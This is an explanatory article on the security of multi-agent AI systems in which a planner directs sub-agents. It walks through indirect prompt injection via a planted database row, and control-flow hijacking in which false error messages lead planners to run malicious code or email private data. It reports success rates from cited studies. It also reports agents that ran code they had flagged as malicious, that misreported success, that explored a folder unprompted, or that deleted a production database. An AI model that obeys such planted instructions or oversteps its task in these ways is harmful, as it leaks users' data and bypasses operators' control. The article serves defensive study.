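# Securing AI systems in which a planner directs specialised agents and merges their results

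## How a planner and its sub-agents work together

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so on its own it cannot look up a staff record or send an email. An *agent* is a language model that a developer has given instructions and *tools*, which are functions, such as a database query or an email sender, that it can call to read or change something outside itself. The agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's *context*, the text the model has in front of it. The model then either makes another call or stops and answers.

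Many AI products now split a request among several agents. One of them, the *planner*, receives the user's request, assigns work to the others, and combines their outputs into a reply. (Makers also call the planner an orchestrator, supervisor, manager, coordinator or lead agent.) The others are *sub-agents*, each with its own instructions and tools. One advantage of this design is that a sub-agent can read hundreds of documents and return a paragraph, which saves space in the planner's context. It also creates a security problem, because the planner then acts on a paragraph about documents it has not read, some of which strangers may have written.

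### One request through a company assistant

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small company assistant in which a planner directs two sub-agents. The database agent translates a plain-English question into SQL, the standard language for databases, runs the query and answers in plain English. It draws on a public table of staff records, which lists people's departments, and a private one, which includes their social security numbers. When the user lacks the right privilege, the database agent cannot read the private table or detect that it exists. The notification agent sends email through a single tool that takes an address, a subject and the message text.

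The planner cannot access the tables or the mail server directly. Its only tools are the two sub-agents, and it has a short description of what each one does. The sub-agents have no information about each other.

Suppose a manager who may see both tables asks which department has the fewest staff, and wants the figure emailed to a colleague. The planner's instructions require it to write a plan before it hands out any work, so it first writes that it will get the figure and then send it. It then uses the sub-agents' descriptions to match each step to a sub-agent, which is called routing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works the same way, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A sub-agent's description is therefore part of the control system, even though it looks like documentation, and anyone who can edit it can change where work goes.

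The planner then writes the database agent an instruction. The database agent has not seen the manager's message, so the instruction has to make sense by itself, and the agent cannot compare it with what the manager wanted. The database agent lists the tables, fetches the layout of the relevant ones, drafts a query, passes the draft through a checking tool and runs it. The layout tool returns sample rows along with the column names, so text from the tables enters the agent's context before the agent has run any query.

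The database agent reports in one sentence that the legal department has the fewest staff, with three people. The planner receives that sentence but not the rows behind it. It tells the notification agent to email the figure, receives a confirmation, and merges the two reports into a reply to the manager. Its instructions are to verify the sub-agents' responses and to give the user a polished answer instead of their raw output, so the manager sees only the planner's wording. Because the planner has no other access to the tables, it can do little to verify the database agent's answer beyond judging whether it looks plausible or asking again.

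Larger requests add dependencies between steps. In *Multiagent*, a worked example from Anthropic (Nowicki, 2026), a planner assembles a sales proposal with three sub-agents. The planner starts a web researcher and a pricing agent at the same time, but waits for the researcher's report before starting the agent that picks case studies, because the choice depends on the customer's likely priorities. Something the researcher read on the open web can therefore shape the case-study agent's instructions, although the two agents never exchange a message.

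### Answers and status reports

The department figure is content that ends up in the reply, while the planner uses the email confirmation to conclude that a step is finished and it can move on. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call the first kind of information data and the second metadata. Error messages and progress updates are also metadata. The distinction matters for security because metadata can change what the system does next even where the developer has protected the content properly.

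The database agent could instead have reported a failure, saying that the query needs an extra permission, which the notification agent can obtain by writing to a certain address. That message doesn't answer the manager's question, but the planner still has to respond. It can retry, ask the manager, or follow the suggestion. A planner that ignored such messages would be useless because real tools often fail. Triedman and colleagues point out that attackers exploit the same responsiveness to errors that makes these systems good at ordinary tasks.

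Nothing in the company assistant separates the two kinds of information. Both arrive as text from the same sub-agent, sometimes in the same sentence, and the sub-agent may have copied an "error message" from the record it was reading. A system's *control flow* is the choice and order of the agents and tools it calls during a task. In *control-flow hijacking*, an attacker makes the system call agents or tools that the attacker has chosen, usually through a false report or error message. Triedman and colleagues showed experimentally that this works on several widely used frameworks.

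### What picks the next agent

How far a false report can spread depends partly on how the system chooses which agent acts next. In the simplest arrangement, the developer fixes the order in advance, so a false report cannot cause an agent to run out of turn. It can still corrupt what the next agent reads, and if the sequence includes an agent that runs code, that agent will still get its turn. Triedman and colleagues found that this arrangement can be hijacked too. A fixed order also works poorly for requests that the developer did not foresee.

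A central planner, like the one in the company assistant, decides what to do next after each sub-agent's report. This lets the system recover from surprises, and means every report can influence that decision.

Some planners also keep written records of the task, which engineers call ledgers. The model for most of these is a system from Microsoft Research that Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, described. Its planner directs four sub-agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run code. Before any of them acts, the planner fills in a *task ledger* with the facts it has, the facts to look up or work out, and its educated guesses, and then adds a step-by-step plan. In every round after that it fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

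- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

A counter goes up whenever the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress. Once the counter passes a threshold (two, in the experiments), the planner stops the round-by-round work, considers what went wrong and what it has learned, and revises the task ledger and the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again.

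Clearing the contexts removes much of the accumulated confusion but leaves the ledger intact, so any false report recorded there as fact remains. Reports of failure also add to the counter, so a web page that keeps producing errors can cause the planner to rewrite its plan. Both points are inferences from the design, not measured effects, but anyone reviewing such a system should check what gets written into the ledger and whose reports it is based on.

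### Products that use the design

Developers can now get most of this ready-made. In July 2026 Microsoft released version 1.0 of the coordination patterns in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building such systems. The patterns include a fixed sequence and a planner modelled on Magentic-One. To use the planner pattern, the developer supplies a goal, a planner and some specialists, and sets limits. The sample code in Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. Microsoft calls the planner the "manager" and writes in the announcement that "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call." Its technical documentation describes an optional pause in which a person approves or revises the plan before work starts, and cautions that the pattern's performance outside the original Magentic-One design is untested.

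Anthropic's hosted service for running agents offers two versions, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. In one, a lead agent delegates tasks and reads what each sub-agent reports. In the other, the lead agent writes a program that runs many agents and passes results from one to the next without the model's direct involvement. This second version falls between a planner and a fixed order, because a model composes the sequence but the sequence can then vary only where the program allows. In the delegating version, each agent has its own conversation history and can have its own tools, but all of them share one file system, one set of stored credentials and one sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Separate conversations therefore do not create separate security zones, since one agent can read a file that another has written.

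OpenAI's toolkit supports two easily confused designs, both described in *Orchestration and handoffs*. In the planner design, a manager calls specialists as tools and writes the final answer itself. The manager can instead hand the conversation over to a specialist, which then replies to the user directly. A handoff has no merging step, so a check that runs only in the planner does not cover the specialist's reply.

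### Whose instructions the system is following

The public staff table in the company assistant has a free-text field for the department name. Suppose someone enters instructions there instead. When the database agent reads that row to answer the manager's question, the text enters its context alongside the developer's and planner's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell who wrote what. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else.

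The attacker in this case needs the manager's session, because the database agent cannot reach the private table in an unprivileged user's session, whatever that user types. Planted text is a way into the manager's session that never requires the attacker to talk to the assistant. Naik and colleagues suggest that the text might be planted by a junior employee with the right to add rows, or by a customer whose complaint the company's software automatically files in a database.

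Computer security had a name for this sort of trick long before language models. A *confused deputy* is a component that someone tricks into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, which turned users' code into something the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to it, and the billing information was lost. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to state which one it was using.

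The database agent is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the manager's access to the private table, and it may act on text written by whoever filled in the department name. Permission checks do not catch this because each step is allowed. The manager can read the private table, and the notification agent can send email. The modern case is, if anything, harder, because a model's context has no slot for user input that the model is guaranteed to treat as separate. Hardy's compiler received the file name through such a slot, so a programmer could at least say which authority should apply to it.

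The places to look for security problems are the *trust boundaries*, where content or requests pass between parts that should not fully trust each other and so must be checked. The company assistant has at least four. Text crosses one when a table row enters the database agent's context, another when that agent reports to the planner, a third when the planner instructs the notification agent, and a fourth when an email leaves the company. The middle two are easy to overlook because the same company runs both sides. Triedman and colleagues compare multi-agent systems with web browsers, which enforce strict rules to keep one site's code away from another site's data. In multi-agent systems, they found the line between trusted and untrusted content blurry and could not tell what mechanisms, if any, protected users.

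### Deceived and attacker-controlled sub-agents

The state of a sub-agent determines what a check at its boundary must withstand. A *deceived* sub-agent still runs the model, code and instructions that its developer chose, but it has read something false or hostile. Triedman and colleagues assume only deception in their attacks, where every agent is benign and the adversary controls only content. Deception can fail. In some of Naik and colleagues' runs, a database agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 described the planted row as a malicious injection, ignored it and answered the question. A deceived sub-agent may well do its next task correctly if the hostile text does not carry over through the agent's history, a shared file or a ledger.

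A sub-agent is *attacker-controlled* if an attacker has altered its instructions, model or code, or runs the outside server that hosts it. It can cause harm without any planted text in the content it reads. For example, it can answer accurately through weeks of testing and then return one false figure, or report a check that it never made. Cleaning the content it reads or telling it more firmly to be careful does not help. The defences that still work are outside the sub-agent, chiefly the limits on the tools and data it can reach and the way the rest of the system treats its reports.

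An attacker who deceives the system may also gain control of the user's machine. In Triedman and colleagues' experiments, misled systems ran code that opened a connection from the user's machine to the attacker's, which let the attacker issue commands directly. Neither sub-agent in the company assistant has a tool for running programs, so deceiving that system is more likely to leak a table than to give an attacker control of a machine. Adding a sub-agent that executes code would change that, even if the other two stayed the same.

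## Mapping where hostile text can enter and where it can go

The company assistant can leak its private table because a stranger's text can travel through the system to a tool that does harm. Securing any such system starts with finding every route of that kind, which takes four steps:

1. List every agent, tool, data store and message channel.
2. Mark whatever carries text that an outsider can influence.
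3. Mark whatever can do harm.
4. Trace every path from the first set of marks to the second.

### The company assistant, mapped

For the assistant that Naik and colleagues built, the first three steps give this table.

| Item | Can an outsider influence its text? | What harm can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Public table | Yes, directly | Every user can read what lands in it |
| Private table | Only if outsiders can write to it | Holds social security numbers |
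| Database agent and its query tool | Yes, through the public table | Reads both tables in a manager's session, and can write to the public one |
| Planner | Yes, through the database agent's reports | Directs both sub-agents |
| Notification agent and its email tool | Yes, through the planner's instructions | Sends any text to any address |
| Reply to the manager | Yes, through the planner | Can mislead the manager |
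| Developer's instructions and sub-agent descriptions | Only if outsiders can edit them | Shape what each agent does and which one gets the work |

The reviewer directly marks only the public table, then marks every agent that reads marked text and everything that agent writes. By the time there is nothing new to mark, all three agents have a mark. Most planner designs will end up the same way, because the planner reads the reports and writes the instructions. The record of how the mark spread is therefore more useful than the list of marked agents, since each channel it travelled along is a possible place for a check.

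Filling in the harm column takes more than searching for dangerous-looking operations. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes an automated search of 67 agent projects that found 23,866 security-sensitive candidates. Few teams could review that many by hand, so the map should also record what text reaches each operation and which checks surround it. These details matter for the query tool, which looks like a tool for reading but can also write.

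Tracing then gives three paths. In the shortest, a planted row leads the database agent to report a false figure, which the manager accepts and includes in the reply.

Another path ends back in the public table. The planted row contains an instruction for the database agent to copy the private data there, where the attacker can read it without any email being sent. Naik and colleagues tried this on versions of the assistant that had no notification agent. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, never emailed the data when it ran the whole assistant. In the version with only a planner and a database agent, it copied the data into the public table about once in 78 runs on the smallest database. A team that had mapped only the email route would have missed this path.

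The longest path ends at the email tool:

1. An attacker adds a row to the public table, with instructions in the department-name field.
2. A manager asks an ordinary question, and the database agent reads the row.
3. The database agent uses the manager's access to fetch the social security numbers from the private table.
4. It reports them to the planner, with a claim that they have to go to a certain address.
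5. The planner tells the notification agent to send them.
6. The notification agent calls the email tool.

No single agent handles this whole path. The database agent has no email tool, and the notification agent never receives the row. *SafeFlow* (2026) calls such a case *cross-agent*, meaning that the unsafe link can be found only by combining the messages, delegations and tool calls. The copying path, by contrast, is *prompt-local*, because the row, the private data and the write all pass through the database agent.

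The email path belongs on the map even if an outsider could not know the table names. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another 2025 model, leaked data in about one in 17 runs on the smallest database when the planted text included the exact query, and in about one in 18 when it did not.

Long paths are easier to assess in pieces. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes a trading system in which a restricted research agent reads the web and a privileged trading agent places orders. A hostile web page first has to make the research agent write a manipulative report, and the report then has to make the trading agent buy. A tester can try each step separately, and if both work, an attacker can chain them, even though the research agent has no permission to trade.

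### Attacker positions and crossings

So far the map has only one kind of attacker, someone who plants text. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguish four starting positions:

- An external attacker controls content or services outside the agent system.
- A user-level attacker works through the ordinary user interface.
- A member attacker controls one or more of the agents.
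- An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the message router, a memory store or the monitoring.

"Outside" here means outside the agent system, so even a junior employee who plants a hostile row in the database counts as an external attacker. If the same employee types requests into the assistant, that is a user-level attack, which is much weaker without a manager's access. A member attacker who has rewritten the database agent's instructions can wait for a manager to log in.

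Two member attackers hold the same position but may differ in whether they can alter messages, shared memory or tools. Yang and colleagues therefore want a threat model to state what the attacker controls and what the system must protect.

They divide the route from attacker to harm into six kinds of crossing:

- *Admission*: something enters the system, such as a row entering the database agent's context.
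- *Message transfer*: text passes between agents, as when the database agent reports to the planner.
- *State propagation*: an agent stores text that later affects another agent or another task. A false entry in a planner's ledger would do this.
- *Authority transfer and action*: text leads an agent to delegate work or use a privileged tool, as when the planner's instruction sets off an email.
- *Collective commitment*: separate outputs become one decision or answer, as when the planner merges its reports.
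- *Detection and intervention*: the system monitors, blocks or reverses what happens at the other five.

In these terms, the email path runs from an external attacker through admission and message transfer to authority transfer and action. Yang and colleagues classify an existing test of control-flow hijacking in the same way. Each step can pass a local check, so the violation is clear only when someone traces the request back to its source.

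The crossings are useful for reminding a reviewer what to ask. At state propagation, for example, the reviewer has to ask whether the assistant keeps conversation histories. The survey's catalogue of recurring attacks is a less reliable guide. It classifies Naik and colleagues' attack as information leakage and lists the typical attackers in that category as users, member agents and infrastructure. That list omits outside content, which is where the company assistant's leak begins.

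### What a planner adds to a single agent

A single agent with a query tool and an email tool could also leak the table, so some of these paths would exist without a planner. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring how much the interaction between agents contributes by removing it and checking whether the failure persists. Naik and colleagues made a similar comparison by trying the copying attack on the database agent alone and then under a planner. On the smallest database, the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in about one in 167 runs alone and one in 42 under a planner. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in about one in 23 runs alone and one in 24 under a planner, so the planner made almost no difference. The effect evidently depends on the model, and a team cannot assume that an agent it has tested alone will behave the same way in a group.

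A planner adds five things to the map. The most obvious is the *reports*, which reach the planner in place of the rows themselves.

*Routing data* consists of the errors and status messages that affect which agent acts next. Naik and colleagues note that a compromised sub-agent has limited reach because it does not know the other agents exist, but the email path shows that this gives little protection. The database agent only has to report that something should go to an address, and the planner, which knows the whole team, finds the agent that can send it.

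The planner also relies on *agent descriptions*, which can be wrong or forged. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. In 10 to 13 per cent of cases, the description did not match the code. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes how an attacker could register a fake agent under a copied description, so that other agents accept it and send it their coordination messages. The map should therefore record who can edit a description or register an agent.

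*Shared memory* lets text reach an agent that never received it in a message. It also lets the text outlast the task that brought it in.

*Delegated authority* means that agents can pass each other credentials as well as text. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a programming assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service. The token leaks to a less privileged coordinating agent during a handoff. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public. A map that follows only text would miss this risk, because it would show the request reaching an agent with no dangerous tools.

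### Comparing the map with the OWASP list

Many teams will start from a checklist instead. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 contributors and released it in December 2025. The right-hand column below shows how each entry applies to the company assistant.

| OWASP risk | Meaning | In the company assistant |
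|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An agent pursues an attacker's aims | The planted row redirects the database agent |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | The email tool sends out private data |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An agent acts with more authority than it should have | The planted text gains the manager's access |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside tools, models or prompts change an agent's behaviour | Depends on who supplies the models and the database tools |
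| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent generates or runs unsafe code | The database agent runs queries that it wrote |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted content affects later tasks | The row stays in the table until someone removes it |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages | Depends on how the agents' messages travel |
| 8. Cascading failures | One bad output spreads through several agents | A false report moves the planner, then the notification agent |
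| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People rely too much on an agent's output | The manager sees only a polished reply |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts independently | Can happen without a planted row |

The list includes problems that a search for hostile text can miss. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is a programming agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted the production database. No attacker's text was involved, so the map would not have shown this problem. The entries on supply chains and on communication between agents also raise questions about the company assistant that the map did not answer.

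However, a checklist does not show the order of events. The email path touches at least four entries: goal hijack, tool misuse, privilege abuse and cascading failures. A team could record four findings, assign them to four people, and never notice that they belong to one attack. It might also miss that restricting the addresses the email tool accepts would break that attack but leave the copying path open. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an attack can enter at one boundary, corrupt something else and do its damage in a third place, and that sorting threats by a single attribute hides this route.

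The evidence behind the list is also thinner for planners than for single agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, tie most of the entries to a named incident, but name none for inter-agent communication or cascading failures, the two that concern planners most. Baek and colleagues looked at 22 attack studies with public code or data and also found mostly single-agent tests. OWASP describes the list as a "clear starting point", but it probably works better as a later check for anything the map left out.

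### Signs of a missing channel

A map can look complete and still lack a channel. Santra and colleagues describe an agent with three harmless-looking tools. One reads an access key and stores it in memory that the tools share, another writes that memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log to a remote debugging service. Together they send the key to a service that does not need it. If the map omits the shared memory or the log, the reviewer cannot trace this path, and all three tools appear safe. The gap becomes apparent when data turns up somewhere that no listed channel could have carried it.

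The company assistant could develop the same fault if its operators logged every agent's conversation and later gave the notification agent a tool that reads the log to explain failed emails. Planted text and private data could then reach the notification agent without passing through the planner, so a check on the planner's instructions would miss them.

This kind of sharing is easy to overlook in code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a short program in which an agent that searches the web can hand over to an agent that sends email. A setting in the line that starts the program gives both agents the same stored session. Ordinary code analysis follows function calls and variables, so it can miss this link. The paper's tool interprets the conventions of five agent frameworks and maps every connection a program permits, because nobody can predict which ones the model will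 use. It also records safeguards, such as the human approval that the example requires before each email. In 5,399 real programs, it found 238 risky routes from prompts to tools.

Santra and colleagues' tool also works from source code and ignores the descriptions. It looks for shared memory, files, network calls, databases, environment variables (settings that a program reads from its surroundings) and data passed to other programs. It traces secrets and hostile text separately because a stranger's text is not secret, and on a single scale of sensitivity, mixing that text with a secret would erase the record of where the text came from.

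Santra and colleagues tested the tool by planting leaks in copies of real agents and scoring how much of each leak a method could reconstruct. Their tool scored 0.98 out of 1, and the best method using only a language model scored 0.90. Asking a model to draw the map is therefore a reasonable start, though they warn that models tend to omit the intermediate steps of long chains. They also ran the tool on 43 unmodified agents, nine of them multi-agent systems. It found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials, and they confirmed each one by hand in the code. The tool needs Python source, so it cannot analyse the inside of a sub-agent that another company hosts. It records "unknown" instead of "safe" when it cannot resolve something, and people who draw maps by hand should do the same.

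A team without such tools can put a harmless but unusual phrase in the public table, run a day of ordinary requests, and then search every log, memory store and sent email for it. If the phrase appears somewhere the map does not explain, the map is missing a channel. This test can miss text that changes what an agent does without being copied. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that runs a tool only if an email mentions the word "urgent". The email determines whether the tool runs, but the tool call may contain none of its words. Running the same requests several times with and without the text, and comparing which tools the agents call, should catch some of these cases.

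Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, argue that threat modelling breaks down when agents can join during a task, because it relies on a stable set of components. It is also hard to find out which text caused an action if the agents belong to different organisations with separate logs. The operator of such a system has to redraw the map whenever an agent joins, and enter any unexamined agent as both a source of hostile text and an unknown harm.

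## How hostile content takes control through a sub-agent's report

The sub-agent's report deserves the closest look of all the channels hostile text could use, because the planner relies on it to choose its next step. An attacker who can shape that report may get the planner itself to issue a harmful instruction as an ordinary step in the user's task.

### A false error message, step by step

Triedman and colleagues formally define control-flow hijacking using a run's *trace*, the list of actions the agents take, in which each action's output leads to the next. In a hijacked run, the attacker specified all the actions that follow an agent's processing of the hostile file or web page.

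Their simplest example has a planner, a sub-agent that reads files and a sub-agent that runs code:

1. The user asks to see the contents of a file, perhaps a saved email attachment.
2. The planner tells the file agent to read it.
3. The file contains what looks like a security error, which claims that the only way to get access is to run the file as a program. Malicious code follows.
4. The file agent reports the error and the supposed remedy.
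5. The planner still has an unfinished task, so it tells the code agent to run the file.
6. The code opens a connection to the attacker's machine, and the attacker can now issue commands on the user's computer.

Every agent here does its job. The file agent accurately relays what it found, the planner tries to get past an error, and the code agent runs what the planner asks. The damage happens at step 4, where the file agent presents a stranger's words as its report. After that, the planner cannot tell a real error from one that somebody wrote into the file.

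The wording of the attack also affects whether it works. Developers train models to resist typical injected instructions, which tell the model to drop its task and do something else. A false error message instead presents the attacker's instruction as a way to finish the user's task.

### How often the attack worked

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. In AutoGen they tried three ways of choosing the next agent: a planner with ledgers (Magentic-One), a planner without them, and a fixed order. They ran the systems on two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini) and two Google models (the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5), but CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI ones. They wrote three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times.

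In the main test, the user asks about a web page, which leads the system to download a file and then run malicious code. The code was undisguised, so a model that read it had a fair chance of recognising its purpose. To count successes safely, the researchers changed the code-running agent to write a marker to a file instead of running the attack.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections |
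|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, planner with ledgers | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, planner without ledgers | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | no figure |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper reports average success rates across models of 45 to 64 per cent, depending on the system. These are easy to confuse with the rates for GPT-4o alone, which range from 58 to 90 per cent. The reported average for AutoGen also looks low, since simple means of the columns above run from about 49 to 77 per cent across the five systems. Even so, the attack usually worked on most combinations.

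The three injection templates in the last column, taken from earlier research, almost never got malicious code to run. This result doesn't extend to injected instructions in general, since the attack on the company assistant succeeded against a planner system.

Comparing the attack with direct requests helps explain why it works. When a user asked for the malicious action directly, systems built on GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of the time and never carried it out; the remaining runs ended in other ways, such as system errors. Systems built on the same model ran the attacker's code in more than half of the hijacking runs. A model's record of refusing harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to what a system built on it will do when the request is presented as a repair. The Gemini models are weaker evidence for this, because they complied with around 40 per cent of the direct requests.

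Success rates also depended on how the attack entered the system. A malicious file already on the user's machine worked in 58 to 77 per cent of runs on AutoGen and CrewAI, but in only 3 per cent on MetaGPT. Putting the false error and the code on a single web page cut AutoGen's rate to about 20 per cent. A screenshot of the page used in the main test, with no machine-readable text, still worked in 27 to 36 per cent of AutoGen runs, so a filter that scans only text would miss some attacks.

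Attacks that required more steps failed more often. In CrewAI with GPT-4o throughout, a web page got the system to open a connection in 62 per cent of runs, but to collect personal data and send it out in only 27 per cent. Triedman and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of steps. They also suggest that better planners complete multi-step attacks more reliably. If so, some of the older systems' apparent safety would be due only to their difficulty in completing such attacks.

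### Warnings that did not stop the system

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it as comments. It then reported success to the planner without mentioning the danger, and the planner ordered it to run the code.

In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file agent then wrote its own version, with a note that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In another CrewAI run, the planner noticed the risk and decided to read the file safely. It created a dummy file to practise on, found that the dummy was not what the user wanted, and then ran the real file.

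In one breach, the user had asked only about a harmless file in the same folder as several attack files. After finishing the task, the system explored the folder on its own, found one of the attack files and ran it.

The researchers picked these individual runs from their logs, so the runs don't show how often this happens. They do show why a refusal by one agent is a poor safeguard. The planner handles a refusal like any other failed step, and it is designed to find another way when a step fails. A refusal protects the whole system only if something outside the agents stops the run in response.

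### One database field and an emailed leak

The company assistant is vulnerable to the same kind of misleading report. Access control does not stop the attack by Naik and colleagues, because the planted row takes effect in a manager's session. But the planner never sees that row, so the planted text has to make the database agent include the instruction to email the numbers in its report.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten versions of the planted text in four styles. Some claimed that the request was blocked until the numbers were sent to a certain address. Others cited a company policy or dictated a format for the answer that included the numbers and a "next step", and one combined all three. Each version came in two forms, one with the exact database command and one for an attacker who does not know the table names.

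They then asked the assistant five harmless questions, such as which department an employee works in, on databases with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. Runs in which the assistant emailed them to the wrong address counted as failed attacks, so the figures understate how often private data left the table.

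The next table gives the expected number of queries per leak, which is the number of runs divided by the number of leaks. The ranges cover the three database sizes.

| Model used for every agent | Attacker knows the table names | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, no leaks on the others | no leaks |
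| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

(The paper's appendix gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini on the largest database.) The figure of 500 for o4-mini comes from a single leak in its 3,000 runs. These rates are small compared with Triedman and colleagues' percentages, but staff may ask such an assistant hundreds of questions a day, and one leak exposes the whole column of numbers.

Hiding the table names helped a little. It roughly doubled the number of queries an attacker needed against GPT-4.1 and had less effect against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Database size had no consistent effect on leaks.

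The style of the text mattered more, and its effect varied by model. The only leak from o4-mini came from text claiming that the request was blocked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was most vulnerable to the policy and combined styles. A team that tests its assistant with only one wording could easily pick one that its model resists.

Even unsuccessful attacks often made the assistant less accurate on harmless questions. GPT-4.1 answered 92 to 100 per cent of them correctly with a clean database, but only 62 to 78 per cent once the database contained the planted text. Users might notice the drop before the assistant leaked anything. Claude Sonnet 4 still answered about 94 per cent or more correctly.

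### A strong planner over weak sub-agents

Using cheaper models below a resistant planner may save money, but in tests by Naik and colleagues the assistant leaked more often with this arrangement than with the reverse. The tests paired the most and least resistant models in their results. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner and GPT-4.1 mini as both sub-agents, the assistant leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries, depending on the database and the form of the attack. With the models swapped, it leaked at most once in 84 queries and never leaked in four of the six conditions.

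GPT-4.1 mini, working as the database agent, paraphrased the planted instruction in its report. The paraphrase kept the request but lost the features that made the original look like an attack, so Claude Sonnet 4 received nothing it would have recognised as one.

The experiment changed both sub-agents at once, so it cannot separate the database agent's effect from the notification agent's. The result is still a reason not to save money on whichever agent reads outside text first, because even a resistant planner can judge only the text that reaches it.

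### The same attack with and without a planner

Naik and colleagues ran the copying attack on two versions of the assistant and the email attack on two others. The figures below are the expected number of queries per successful attack on the smallest database, for an attacker who knows the table names.

| Model | Database agent alone (copying) | Planner and database agent (copying) | Planner, database and notification agents (email) | The same with report and calendar agents (email) |
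|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 39 |
| o4-mini | 42 | 16 | 500 | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 12 | no leaks | no leaks |

(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's summary table has 33 and 8 in the last two columns, where its detailed tables have the 17 and 22 shown here.)

The attacker's goal changes halfway across each row, so only the two copying versions can be compared with each other, and likewise the two email versions. Adding a planner to the database agent made copying slightly easier for most models here. Adding two more sub-agents to the email version had no consistent effect across the full set of results.

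Claude Sonnet 4 was unusual in resisting the email attack but not the copying one, even though the planted texts were almost identical. In the email version, the database agent typically flagged the row as malicious. In a logged run of the copying version, it took the planted text for a genuine notice that something was blocking the request and tried a simpler query. Naik and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that Anthropic's safety training had taught the model to treat signs of phishing, such as a suspicious email address, with caution. Whatever the cause, the model's resistance depended on what the attack looked like, and the copying attack reached the same data by a different route.

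With Claude Sonnet 4 too, when the attacker did not know the table names, the database agent copied the data only if it was working under a planner.

### Requests that come from another agent

Sub-agents can accept the planner's instructions too readily, just as the planner can accept their reports too readily, because most of their information about a task comes from those instructions. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models are more likely to follow instructions from another agent than from a user or a document.

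One study tested whether 18 models would install malware when given access to a terminal, through which an agent can run any command on a computer. The request was either typed by a user, hidden in a document as white text on a white background, or passed along by another agent that had read the document. Seventeen models installed the malware when the user asked, fifteen when the request was hidden in the document, and all eighteen when the other agent asked.

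Three models account for the gap between documents and agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 ignored the request to install malware when they found it in a document but complied when another agent made it. Llama 4 also refused when the user made the request. The other fifteen models were vulnerable either way, so the study provides stronger evidence of how easily these models installed malware than of how much they favour other agents.

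The method also favours the attacker, because Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts per model on each route and counted the model as vulnerable if any one worked. However, their results for single prompts show the same pattern. The best prompt hidden in a document succeeded against 78 per cent of the models, while one prompt passed on by an agent succeeded against all of them.

The researchers suggest that safety training has focused on requests from humans. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the receiving agent's instructions stated that other agents would call on it to complete operations. Real sub-agents usually have similar instructions, so the result is relevant to them under either explanation.

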